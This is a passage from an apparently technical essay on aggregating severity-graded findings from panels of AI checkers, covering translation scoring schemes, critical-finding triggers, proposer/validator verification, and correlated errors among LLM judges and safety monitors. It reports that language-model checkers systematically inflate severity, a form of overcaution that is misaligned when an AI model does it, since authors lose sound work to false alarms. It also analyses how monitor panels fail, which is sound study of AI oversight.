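- Neutral (multiplier 0): a matter of preference, or an error that isn't the translator's fault.
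- Minor (1): a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
- Major (5): a serious effect on these qualities, for example because the meaning changes.
- Critical (25): the whole text is unfit for its purpose, or the error could cause serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

Each error's penalty is its severity multiplier times a weight for its type. The score is the total penalty per 1,000 words. In one example, a text passes with at most 10 points per 1,000 words, which allows ten minor errors or two major ones if all types have weight 1. Customers can choose other limits, so a buyer of legal translations might allow 5 points and a buyer of technical help pages might allow 28.

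Because the score is divided by length, a long enough text can pass despite a critical error. At a limit of 10 points, a text whose only error is critical fails at 1,000 words but passes at 2,500 or more. At a limit of 28, it passes at about 900. Many quality systems therefore automatically fail any text with a critical error, whatever its score, as Lommel and colleagues note. This combination of a trigger and a weighted sum is close to the mixed rule, except that lesser faults count by weight instead of by the number of checkers who object.

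The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) is an example of a pure weighted sum. Its multipliers are 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, and the quality mark is

100 − 100 × (total penalty)/(number of characters in the sample)

With an error-type weight of 1, one critical error in a sample of 1,500 characters reduces the mark from 100 to zero. In a sample of 15,000 characters, the same error leaves a mark of 90, even though a critical error by definition makes the content unfit for use. The formula has no separate rule for critical errors, though a contract could add one.

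Even the weights of lesser errors can change which translation scores better. Suppose one translation has four minor errors and another of the same length has one major error, again with equal weights for all error types. Under the usual MQM multipliers, the penalties are 4 and 5, so the translation with the minor errors scores better. Under the European Parliament's multipliers, the penalties are 200 and 150, so the order reverses. The ratio between the multipliers is a judgement about how many minor errors are as bad as one major error, so neither scheme is wrong.

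Reviewers also don't always agree with the calculated score. A large buyer of translations asked its reviewers to note where the score differed from their own impression, and found it too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. One major mistranslation was enough to fail a single page, but the buyer would fail a seven-page text at three or four, whereas a score that scaled with length would fail it only at more than seven. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which readers who have seen several errors become more alert to the next. They propose a non-linear score in which the error tolerance grows more slowly than the length of the text.

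A team that scores AI-written work must also choose between counting faults per item and counting them per line or page. Dividing by length makes little sense for critical faults, because one false step can ruin a proof of ten steps or a thousand.

### When minor faults add up to a serious one

A short calculation shows when a weighted sum is the right rule. Suppose an item has several findings, each about a different fault. Finding i is real with probability pᵢ, and the fault would then do harm hᵢ if released, measured in false alarms. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that blocking an item always costs one unit, and ignore faults that nobody reported. If the harms simply add up, the team should block the item when

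p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … > 1

Each finding's weight is its expected harm. If ordinary findings are real 60% of the time and the fault's harm is 0.5, each has a weight of 0.3. Three such findings are not enough to block the item, but four are. When a critical fault's harm is 100, a single critical finding is enough to block the item if such findings are real more than 1% of the time. The team has to measure how often AI checkers' critical findings are real.

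This formula requires each finding to concern a different fault, though the findings don't need to be independent. An MQM reviewer marks each error once, while ten AI checkers may all report the same typo. If each report added a point, the typo would use up the whole allowance of the 1,000-word text above. Repeated reports make the fault more likely to be real, but they don't make it more harmful. A panel that adds up severities should therefore merge duplicate findings first.

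The combined harm of several faults also isn't always the sum of their separate harms. A hundred typos in a proof never make its theorem false, so a weighted sum with a limit of 30 would reject a correct proof because of them. In code, two minor faults can be dangerous together. A function that doesn't check its input may be harmless while only trusted programs call it, and a public page that calls the function may be harmless if the function checks its input. Neither class limits nor a weighted sum will detect that both safeguards are missing. The PCAOB's auditors can, because they must examine related deficiencies together before they settle on a grade. An AI panel could copy this by having one checker read the merged list of findings and look for combinations that deserve a higher grade.

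### Agreement between graders on severity

All of these rules depend on the grades, and graders often disagree. Trained linguists reviewing translations disagree about where an error begins and ends, its type and its severity. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of language rather than to poor training, but say that training and monitoring improve agreement over time. They don't report how often two reviewers assign the same severity to the same error, which a designer would need to know.

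Severity also depends on context. A misplaced comma is usually trivial, but it can be critical in a sensitive passage, as Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, points out in its grading framework.

Reviewers agree more on whole samples than on single sentences, partly because grading errors cancel out when penalties are added up. Suppose a text has ten minor and ten major errors, for an MQM penalty of 60, and a reviewer confuses minor with major 10% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the penalty typically changes by only about 5 points. According to Lommel and colleagues, a rating has low variability only if the sample is longer than about 200 sentences, or 3,400 words.

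Grading errors can't cancel out under a critical-finding trigger, because a single grade can decide the outcome. If a reviewer wrongly calls 5% of major errors critical, a text with ten major errors has a 40% chance of failing for a critical error that it doesn't contain. In a weighted sum, each such mistake adds 20 points. Most code changes and proofs also have only a few findings, so even grading errors between the lower grades have little chance to cancel out.

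The American Translators Association has two reviewers grade each 250-word translation in its certification exam, because one page is too little text for a single reviewer's score to be reliable.

Factories avoid much of the inconsistency in grading by classifying defects before inspection begins. The Department of Defense standard defines a classification of defects as a list of a product's possible defects, sorted by seriousness. The vehicle specification lists a badly fitted bilge pump as a minor defect, so an inspector only has to recognise it. A software team could write a similar list, with leaked passwords as critical and unclear variable names as ordinary. Such a list makes grades more consistent but cannot anticipate every context, such as a contract in which a comma changes the meaning. The team could let a checker depart from the listed grade if it gives a reason that someone else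 can verify.

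## Letting one critical finding block an item

When checkers grade their findings by severity, a team can require less agreement to block an item over a critical fault than over an ordinary one. Under the mixed rule, one critical finding is enough to block an item, but blocking it over ordinary findings takes k objections. The rule suits faults that are rare and very harmful, but it depends on checkers reserving the critical grade for such faults.

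### The mixed rule in the running example

Suppose that 80 of the team's 100 faulty items a day have an ordinary fault and 20 have a critical one. The other 900 items are sound, as before. Each of the three checkers reports a critical finding, an ordinary finding or nothing, with these probabilities:

| Item | Critical finding | Ordinary finding | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2% | 8% | 90% |
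| Ordinary fault | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| Critical fault | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The checkers still object to 70% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. The only change is that faults now have severity grades. Releasing an item with a critical fault is as bad as 100 false alarms, and releasing one with an ordinary fault is as bad as 5.

With k = 2, the mixed rule releases an item if no checker reports anything, or if one checker reports an ordinary finding and the other two report nothing. It releases a sound item with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.08 × 0.9² ≈ 0.923, so the false-alarm rate is 7.7%. It releases an item with a critical fault with probability 0.3³ + 3 × 0.10 × 0.3² = 0.054, so it catches 94.6% of such items.

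| Rule | Critical faults caught | Ordinary faults caught | False-alarm rate | Daily cost in false-alarm units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-objection veto | 97.3% | 97.3% | 27.1% | 309 |
| Two objections of three | 78.4% | 78.4% | 2.8% | 544 |
| Critical-finding trigger alone | 93.6% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 524 |
| Mixed rule | 94.6% | 79.8% | 7.7% | 258 |

The mixed rule catches almost as many critical faults as the veto and raises less than a third as many false alarms. The trigger alone takes few resources to run but releases most ordinary faults. At 5 units each, these total more units than the critical faults it misses.

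No other rule based on the same reports can do better. To see why, sort the day's items by what the checkers reported and compare the loss from releasing each group with the loss from blocking it:

| Reports | Sound | Ordinary fault | Critical fault | Loss if released | Loss if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 656.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 65 | 656 |
| One ordinary finding | 175.0 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 124 | 175 |
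| One critical finding | 43.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 329 | 44 |
| Two ordinary findings | 15.6 | 30.4 | 0.2 | 170 | 16 |
| Any other combination | 9.6 | 32.3 | 15.5 | 1,712 | 10 |

Releasing is cheaper in the top two rows and blocking is cheaper in the rest, which is exactly what the mixed rule does.

When only one checker reports a critical finding and the others report nothing, the item is sound 91% of the time and has a critical fault only 7% of the time. Blocking it is still right, because the roughly three critical faults in that group would do over seven times as much harm as the 44 false alarms. Most of the blocks that authors see will be false alarms, so a team that adopts this rule should expect complaints and not take them as proof that the rule is bad.

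The exact weight given to a critical fault matters little. With ordinary faults weighted at 5 units, the mixed rule remains the best as long as missing a critical fault is 12 to 194 times as bad as a false alarm. Below 12, a lone critical finding no longer justifies blocking. Above 194, even a lone ordinary finding justifies blocking, because a few ordinary findings are critical faults that the checker graded too low.

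### When checkers grade too high

Suppose the checkers start to exaggerate and mark half of their ordinary findings on sound items as critical. Each checker now reports a critical finding on 6% of sound items instead of 2%. The mixed rule's false-alarm rate rises from 7.7% to 17.4%, or 156 sound items a day, and its daily cost rises to 345. This is higher than the veto's daily cost, which stays at 309 because the veto ignores grades.

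Exaggeration does less damage if it affects all items alike. If checkers also call half of the ordinary findings on faulty items critical, the rule catches more faults too, and its cost is 283. If checkers call every finding critical, the mixed rule becomes the one-objection veto.

Language models tend to grade severity too high. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) had eight models grade 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays outsiders for reporting software vulnerabilities. The vendor and the reporter had already agreed on each report's severity under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight properties of a vulnerability into a score from 0 to 10. At least 45% of the models' scores were too high with every combination of model and prompt, and 91% were too high with the worst combination. The best combinations put just under half of the reports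 at the right level, about ten percentage points more than rating every report medium would have.

One combination did not show this bias, since it scored 47.9% of the reports too low and its errors were roughly balanced. The bias was strongest at the bottom of the scale. When the prompt included one worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Seven of the eight models rated too many reports as high, but they rated between 2 and 46 as critical, when 43 were. A trigger set at "critical" would therefore be less affected by this inflation than one set at "high", although the counts don't show whether the models chose the right reports.

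Feng and colleagues read the models' reasoning on a few reports to find out what went wrong. One report describes a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files, and mentions that the attacker could use it to plant login keys. The flaw itself discloses no data, yet every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as high. The models treated possible later harm as if the report had demonstrated it. They also mistook severe damage for an attack that crosses a security boundary, which CVSS scores separately, and assumed the worst wherever a report left something out.

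This is to be expected, because one plausible attack is enough to justify a high grade, while a low grade requires evidence that no worse attack exists. Reports rarely contain such evidence. An AI checker that reads a single code change often lacks it too, because it can't see what calls the function or what data passes through it.

Most of the models in this test are well behind current ones. The researchers tried a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. One concerned a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers reorganised the report to separate the reporter's claims from the demonstrated effects, the score fell to 4.2. The US National Vulnerability Database gives the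 flaw 3.5, but Huntr's label is 8.1, so it isn't clear that 6.1 was too high.

*Prompting the Priorities* (2025) found the same tendency in a related task, where models recommend how urgently to deal with a vulnerability. It suggests that the cause may be cautious habits or training data full of serious vulnerabilities.

These tests start from vulnerabilities that people have already reported, but a trigger also has to cope with false findings from the checker. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings as high or critical. Reviewers examined 1,752 of those 6,202. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical grade. About 9% were therefore false and another 28% were real but overrated,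 so the overrated findings made up three quarters of the undeserved grades.

TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* attributes this review to independent researchers, while The Decoder reports that Anthropic did part of it. The figures also don't count critical faults that the model missed or graded too low. Still, they are much better than those in the running example, where only 35% of critical findings concern a critical fault. Part of the difference may come from the code, because these shares depend on how common serious faults are.

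Exaggerating the severity of a real fault is often harmless. In the running example, any ordinary fault that the team knows is real justifies blocking the item anyway. Exaggeration does damage when the fault is trivial, such as a typo in a comment, or imaginary.

A team can reduce inflation by asking checkers for facts instead of a grade. For a security flaw, these might include whether the attacker needs an account, what the attacker can do immediately after exploiting it, and what the checker could not establish. A fixed formula then computes the grade, though a checker can still inflate it by overstating the facts. Using a formula also removes arithmetic errors. Feng and colleagues saw such errors in two models that listed a vulnerability's properties and then answered 9.8 where the CVSS formula gives 10.0.

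OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a tool that builds a model of what a software project does, what it trusts and where it is exposed, then uses that model to grade findings. OpenAI reports that during testing the tool cut the rate of findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90% and the rate of false positives by more than half. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so the remaining error could be large or small.

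The severity level that triggers a block greatly affects how many changes are stopped. According to the same announcement, the tool scanned over 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and reported 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. Blocking only on critical findings would stop at most about one change in 1,500, while blocking on high-severity findings as well would stop up to one in about 105.

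### Items with many parts

A long proof or a large code change gives checkers many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a team splits each item into 50 parts and assigns one checker to each part. If each checker has a 2% chance of reporting a critical fault in a sound part, and false alarms are independent, a rule that lets one critical finding block an item will block 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of sound items. With three checkers on every part, it would block 95%.

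The catch rate becomes misleading too. If the checker has a 60% chance of seeing a critical fault in one part of an item, the trigger blocks 85 of every 100 such items. In 25 of those 85, however, the checker missed the real fault and reported an imaginary one in another part. The author would then fix the wrong thing, or argue successfully that nothing needs fixing, and resubmit the item with the critical fault still in it.

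Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% for an item with 50 parts would require a rate of about 0.1% for each part. Using the same threshold for every part also penalises longer items. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per part, the trigger would block 18% of sound items with 10 parts and 87% of those with 100.

Real checks are not fully independent, which keeps false alarms lower when any one finding can block an item. In the test by Huang and colleagues, up to seven checks per proof raised the false-alarm rate from 7.7% to 14.3%. Seven independent checks, each with a 7.7% false-alarm rate, would have raised it to 43%. The increase was probably smaller partly because false alarms clustered in the same proofs. Some proofs also had fewer than seven parts, and shorter parts may draw fewer objections.

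Checking each finding a second time is a more direct remedy. If the second check dismisses 90% of the false critical findings, their rate per part falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the trigger blocks about 10% of sound 50-part items instead of 64%.

### Confirming a finding before it blocks

OSVERIFY, the method that raised the catch rate so much in the Putnam test by Nie and colleagues, splits verification into two roles. A *proposer* looks for possible errors, and a *validator* decides whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The idea is that finding an error means searching the whole solution, while judging a suspected error only requires looking closely at one claim.

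The proposer reads the full solution, then splits it into halves and then quarters, searching each piece separately. It always sees the complete solution, so that it doesn't mistake a step proved elsewhere for a gap. It is instructed to report important steps that lack justification, even in borderline cases, because the validator will check the report. On one set of 200 solutions, the proposer made about six searches and raised about 3.4 suspected errors per solution.

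The validator receives the problem, the solution and one suspected error, and judges that error 16 times. Let p(e) be the share of these runs that call error e real and substantial. The solution's score is

s = the largest p(e) among all suspected errors

and OSVERIFY rejects the solution if s reaches a threshold. This is a critical-finding trigger in which each finding has to win a vote before it can block. Taking the largest value instead of the sum means that ten weak suspicions about different steps never add up to a rejection.

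What counts as substantial depends on the researchers' instructions for each set of problems. For contest solutions, a missing argument is substantial if a competent reader couldn't easily supply it. For research problems, where experts accept a sketch, the same omission is minor unless there is a specific reason to think the step fails.

The table gives the average share of faulty solutions that each method caught when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones. All the voting rules use 16 votes on the whole solution.

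| Model and problems | One-objection veto | All 16 must object | Best voting threshold | OSVERIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Putnam | 0% | 19.7% | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Hard2Verify | 1.8% | 33.3% | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, First Proof | 0% | 29.8% | 35.9% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Putnam | 0% | 34.6% | 58.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, Hard2Verify | 82.9% | 50.9% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
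| GPT-5-mini, First Proof | 0% | 32.3% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

Hard2Verify consists of AI-written solutions to contest problems, and First Proof consists of research problems. A zero means that the veto rejected more than 5% of valid solutions, so Nie and colleagues counted it as a rule that passes everything, even if it had caught flawed solutions. The veto reliably stayed within the 5% limit in only one of the six cases, where OSVERIFY was less than three points better.

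The sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows two false alarms on the Putnam problems and one on each of the others. The results also varied with the votes the researchers drew, with a standard deviation of 14 points for OSVERIFY's 70.4%. And the researchers chose these thresholds using the same solutions they tested on.

A fairer test on the Putnam problems, with thresholds chosen on 100 other valid solutions, supports the main result. With a target of at most 5% false alarms, OSVERIFY rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and caught 45 of 58 faulty ones (77.6%). Voting on whole solutions had no usable threshold at that limit.

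When both methods could use about 128,000 tokens (units of text that the model reads or writes) per solution on the Putnam problems, OSVERIFY caught 86.2% and voting caught 41.4%, so OSVERIFY's advantage doesn't come simply from doing more work. Adding the validator also helped other methods. On Hard2Verify, it raised the modular method of Barkallah and colleagues from 89.6% to 94.4% under the 5% limit.

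Nie and colleagues improved the validator further by training gpt-oss-120b on 1,687 suspected errors, rewarding it for telling substantial ones from the rest. Under the 5% limit, the catch rate rose to 89.6% on the Putnam problems and 62.3% on First Proof, but fell slightly to 83.2% on Hard2Verify. The validator already confirmed nearly every real error that the proposer found on Hard2Verify, so only a better proposer could have raised the catch rate there.

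A confirmed error still doesn't always justify blocking an item. The researchers used OSVERIFY with stronger models to review 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and it found mistakes in all of them that human experts confirmed. The main conclusions of all 11 still held after corrections. A rule that rejects a paper over any real mistake would have rejected every one, whereas sending the findings back to the authors improved the papers.

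### What a validator costs when missed faults are worse

OSVERIFY is meant to protect rare valid solutions, so its validator is instructed to treat confirming a false error as worse than dismissing a real one.

In the running example, by contrast, releasing a critical fault is much worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose the team adds a validator to recheck every item that has one critical finding and no other objection. If the validator dismisses 90% of the findings on sound items and 10% of those on faulty ones, the team avoids 39 false alarms a day but releases one more critical fault about every three days. The extra faults add about 33 units a day, so the daily cost falls only from 258 to 252. The validator would do more harm than good if it dismissed more than about 12% of the findings on faulty items.

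A team that ships payment software therefore can't copy OSVERIFY's instructions unchanged. It needs a validator that dismisses a critical finding only on strong evidence, for example after running the code and failing to produce the reported fault. OpenAI says Codex Security tests findings in an isolated environment where possible. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces a vulnerability that Mythos found and grades its severity again before reporting it. Reproducing a fault is good evidence that it's real, but failing to reproduce it is weaker evidence that it isn't, because the fault may need conditions the test environment lacks.

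### Letting any judge mark a claim as wrong

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) apply a one-judge rule to single claims instead of whole items. Their system splits an AI-written answer about a contract into separate pieces of information, labels each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists important points the answer left out. Incorrect pieces get a red label, the one that matters most to the customers.

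The researchers combined three judges in several ways. In one version, a red label from any judge stands, and the majority decides everything else. They describe this as the best method in the text, with an accuracy of 0.852, but the results table gives plain majority voting 0.854. The difference is too small to show which method is better, and accuracy is a poor measure here because human experts had marked only 24 of 2,144 pieces as incorrect.

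The number of red labels is more informative. Majority voting produced 1 and the any-judge rule produced 3. The judges were fine-tuned versions of a small model that hardly ever gave a red label, and letting one judge decide helps little when none of them objects. After the researchers replaced two of the judges with versions trained on additional incorrect answers, the any-judge rule produced 20 red labels, close to the experts' 24, and accuracy fell slightly to 0.845. Enguehard and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 were on the right pieces, so the catch rate is unknown.

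A red label doesn't block an answer by itself. But the researchers also tested a way to decide which answers a lawyer needs to read, and there a single one is enough. They compute a correctness score,

correct pieces/(correct pieces + incorrect pieces)

and clear an answer only if this score is exactly 1 and the answer is also relevant enough. One incorrect piece therefore sends the whole answer to a lawyer, however many correct pieces surround it. On 150 questions about public contracts, the system cleared 51 answers. Human reviewers gave these an average correctness of 0.96, so at least some of them contained errors that the system had missed.

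### Voting on findings or on whole items

LeMAJ's judges vote on each piece of an answer, while the k-of-n rules count votes on the whole item. The two can give opposite results. Suppose a proof rests on three claims, and each of three checkers rejects a different one:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| Checker B | accept | reject | accept | reject |
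| Checker C | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Majority | accept | accept | accept | reject |

Every claim passes by two votes to one, so a majority vote on each claim releases the proof. But all three checkers think the proof is faulty, so a majority vote on the whole proof blocks it. This is the *doctrinal paradox*, which takes its name from courts. A majority of judges may find that a contract forbade an act, and a different majority may find that the defendant committed it. Yet most of the judges may hold that the defendant isn't liable.

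Probability helps to decide between the two votes. Suppose 10% of proofs are faulty and each of these has one false claim, equally likely to be any of the three. A checker rejects a false claim 70% of the time and a true one 3.5% of the time, so it objects to about 10% of sound proofs, as before. If claim 1 is false, A was right and both B and C missed it. Compared with a sound proof, that multiplies the odds of a fault by

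(0.7/0.035) × (0.3/0.965)² ≈ 1.9

The factor is the same for the other two claims, so the odds that the proof is faulty rise from 1:9 to about 1:4.7, or an 18% chance. If all three checkers had rejected the same claim, the chance would be over 99%.

Three objections to different claims are much weaker evidence than a count of three suggests, because two checkers contradict each one. They still almost double the odds of a fault. The team should block the proof if a missed error is worse than about 4.7 false alarms and release it otherwise.

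The answer changes if the checkers specialise. If A examines only claim 1, B only claim 2 and C only claim 3, no checker has contradicted another, and the chance that the proof is faulty is 69%. A majority vote on claims would make no sense here because, like an average of scores, it would count approvals from checkers that never looked for the fault. A panel with one checker for security and another for performance is closer to this case.

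Letting any checker's critical finding block an item avoids the paradox, because the result is the same whether the team collects votes by claim or by item. The other part of the mixed rule, which blocks an item after two ordinary objections, is still exposed to the paradox because the objections may concern different faults. A team that records what each objection is about could block an item when two checkers report the same ordinary fault, and require a third objection when they report different ones.

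In OSVERIFY, the validator's runs vote on each finding separately. If a third of the runs confirm each of three suspected errors, the solution's score is only one third and it passes at any high threshold, even if nearly every run would have found some reason to reject it. This may partly explain why OSVERIFY accepts valid solutions that draw many different unfounded objections.

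## When checkers make the same mistakes

Most of the calculations so far assume that checkers err independently. AI checkers often don't, partly because they learn from similar data and follow the same instructions. This changes the error rates of every rule and can weaken the one-objection veto the most.

### A shared verdict half the time

In the running example, three checkers each catch 70% of faulty items and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. Suppose all three give the same verdict on a random half of the items, as if only one of them had read the item, and vote independently on the other half. Each checker's error rates stay the same, so testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal the change.

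On items with a shared verdict, the veto misses 30% of faults. On the others, all three checkers have to miss the fault separately. Overall, the veto misses

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ ≈ 16.4%

of faulty items, instead of 2.7%. The same averaging gives the other figures:

| Objections needed to block | Faults missed, independent | Faults missed, half shared | False-alarm rate, independent | False-alarm rate, half shared |
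|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 2.7% | 16.4% | 27.1% | 18.6% |
| 2 (majority) | 21.6% | 25.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 3 (all) | 65.7% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Every rule now performs halfway between an independent panel and a single checker. Majority's catch rate drops from 78.4% to 74.2%, still slightly above a single checker's 70%. The veto loses more because independent checkers would have raised its catch rate from 70% to 97.3%, and half of that gain is gone. It releases six times as many faulty items as the independent calculation predicts, while majority releases only about a fifth more.

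The veto's miss rate is only 2.7% because it is the product of three separate miss rates, and even a modest chance of a shared miss is large by comparison. Requiring all three checkers to object has the same weakness with false alarms, which become about 50 times as common when checkers share mistakes. The veto's false-alarm rate falls, because the checkers' false alarms overlap more often.

Shared mistakes don't change the choice between the veto and majority rules. The two rules differ only on items with exactly one objection, and a split vote can only happen when the checkers vote independently, so the rules still break even when a missed error is as bad as 11.6 false alarms. But an item that all three checkers pass is now faulty 2.2% of the time, up from 0.4%. Even these items are too risky to release without further review if a missed error is worse than about 45 false alarms, compared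 with 243 when the checkers are independent.

### Voting in safety shutdown systems

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants face the same choice. Several channels, each with its own sensor, measure a quantity such as the pressure in a vessel. In a one-out-of-two system, either channel can shut the plant down, while a two-out-of-three system requires two channels to agree. A failure to act in an emergency corresponds to a missed error, and a spurious shutdown to a false alarm. A spurious shutdown halts production, and stopping and restarting a plant can be dangerous.

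Some failures affect every channel at once, such as when a technician calibrates all the sensors with the same faulty instrument. Engineers describe these with the *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause. If a channel fails with probability q, all channels fail together with probability βq, however many there are.

Suppose each channel fails to act in 1% of emergencies and calls for a shutdown without cause in 1% of quiet periods. These figures are only illustrative:

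| System | Fails to act, β = 0 | Fails to act, β = 5% | Spurious shutdown, β = 0 | Spurious shutdown, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two | 0.010% | 0.059% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.030% | 0.077% | 0.030% | 0.077% |

With independent channels, the one-out-of-two system fails to act only a third as often as the other system, but it causes many more spurious shutdowns. With a beta factor of 5%, it fails only about a quarter less often, because common causes produce most of the failures in both systems. Adding channels cannot bring the failure rate below 0.05%, so engineers try to lower the beta factor by using different types of sensor or separate power supplies.

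In the checker example, half of each checker's misses come from shared verdicts, so β is 50%. Engineers usually work with values of 10% or less.

### Faults that every checker misses

Checkers can miss the same faults without copying one another, because some faults are harder to spot. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability α of getting past a check. The share that gets past k checks is then the average of αᵏ, which is larger than the k-th power of the average α.

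Suppose every checker always misses the same 20% of faults and misses each of the rest 12.5% of the time. Each checker still misses 30% overall, but three of them under a veto miss 20.2%, and more checks cannot bring this below 20%. The student-code test by Jain and colleagues may have had such a floor, since all 14 checkers missed about a quarter of the invalid comments.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when all agents rely on the same incomplete information about an item, adding more agents cannot reduce the error rate below a certain minimum. It also proves that the agents' outputs alone cannot show whether their consensus is correct. Labelled items are therefore the only way to detect shared mistakes like those that skewed the earlier Weaver calculation.

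The same paper gives a limit on what one more checker can add. After k checkers, another of the same kind will on average catch at most s/k new faulty items, where s is the number of confirmed faulty items that exactly one of the k flagged. A new catch must be a fault that all k missed. Catching such a fault can't be more likely than catching one that the first k − 1 missed, which is exactly as likely as the k-th checker being the only one of the k to catch it.

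In the shared-verdict example, about 9.5 faulty items a day get exactly one objection, so a fourth checker would catch at most 3.2 more a day. The true figure is about 0.9. The limit holds even when errors are dependent, but only if the checkers are interchangeable, so it doesn't apply to a new kind of checker.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and of 71 models on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

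These figures measure which wrong answer the models choose. A checker that can only pass or object has just one way to be wrong about an item, so for a panel the important question is how often checkers err on the same items. The usual measure is the correlation ρ between two checkers' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. For n checkers with an average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent votes is

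n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In the shared-verdict example ρ is 0.5, so the three checkers are worth 1.5 votes. Measurements from 2026 include:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models, two prompts each (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
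| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Judges of e-commerce labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models come from different companies, and their correlation is slightly higher than in the running example. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones,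 where the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, which has fixed answers and on which the majority was right 92.7% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) is more favourable to panels. Its 21 configurations were worth only 2.6 votes, but together they beat every individual judge.

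Wrong labels can make these correlations look too high, especially for accurate models. If a benchmark's label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. The three frontier models disagreed with about 8% of the RewardBench labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges with independent errors would still show a correlation of about 0.43. The researchers found that random label errors hardly changed their estimate for the ten open-weight judges, but those judges make far more mistakes of their own, so label errors matter less.

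The effective number of votes also doesn't determine a rule's error rates. In a simulation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, part of the panel shared a weakness. As the resulting errors became more common, the apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though majority decisions became less reliable. A team that is considering a veto should directly measure the share of known faulty items that every checker passes.

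### Safety judges that change their verdicts on different items

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found much less overlap between models, but they measured something else. Four small models judged whether an AI agent's recorded actions complied with a written safety policy. The researchers then reworded the policy without changing its meaning and noted which verdicts flipped. For every pair of judges, both verdicts flipped on fewer than 20% of the items where at least one did.

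If two judges each flipped on 15% of items independently, the overlap would be about 8%. The low overlap therefore suggests that sensitivity to wording is mostly specific to each model. But a flip only shows that a verdict is unstable, and a judge can be consistently wrong. With the original wording, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 63% to 88% of items.

Weng and colleagues suggest that a panel could reduce these flips, because a majority verdict changes only if enough judges flip at once. Under a veto, a single flip to "unsafe" decides the verdict, so independent flips add more false alarms.

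The study also illustrates how shared instructions can be a common cause of error, which is easy to overlook. When the researchers switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, the four judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and all but one of the 398 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". The judges were right to follow the policy, but any mistake in a shared policy affects the whole panel.

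### Testing the claim that errors fall as pᵏ

*MAVERICK* (Dong, Yao and Dong, 2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, claims to escape the trade-off between the two errors. Its system uses three agents to check whether references are real. The agents have different evidence sources, thresholds and criteria, and the system accepts a reference automatically only if all three agree. Ambiguous cases go to a person.

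The claimed pᵏ is the veto's miss rate for independent checkers, with p as each agent's chance of accepting a fabricated reference and k as the number of agents. (The preprint calls an accepted fabrication a false positive, while here it is a missed error.)

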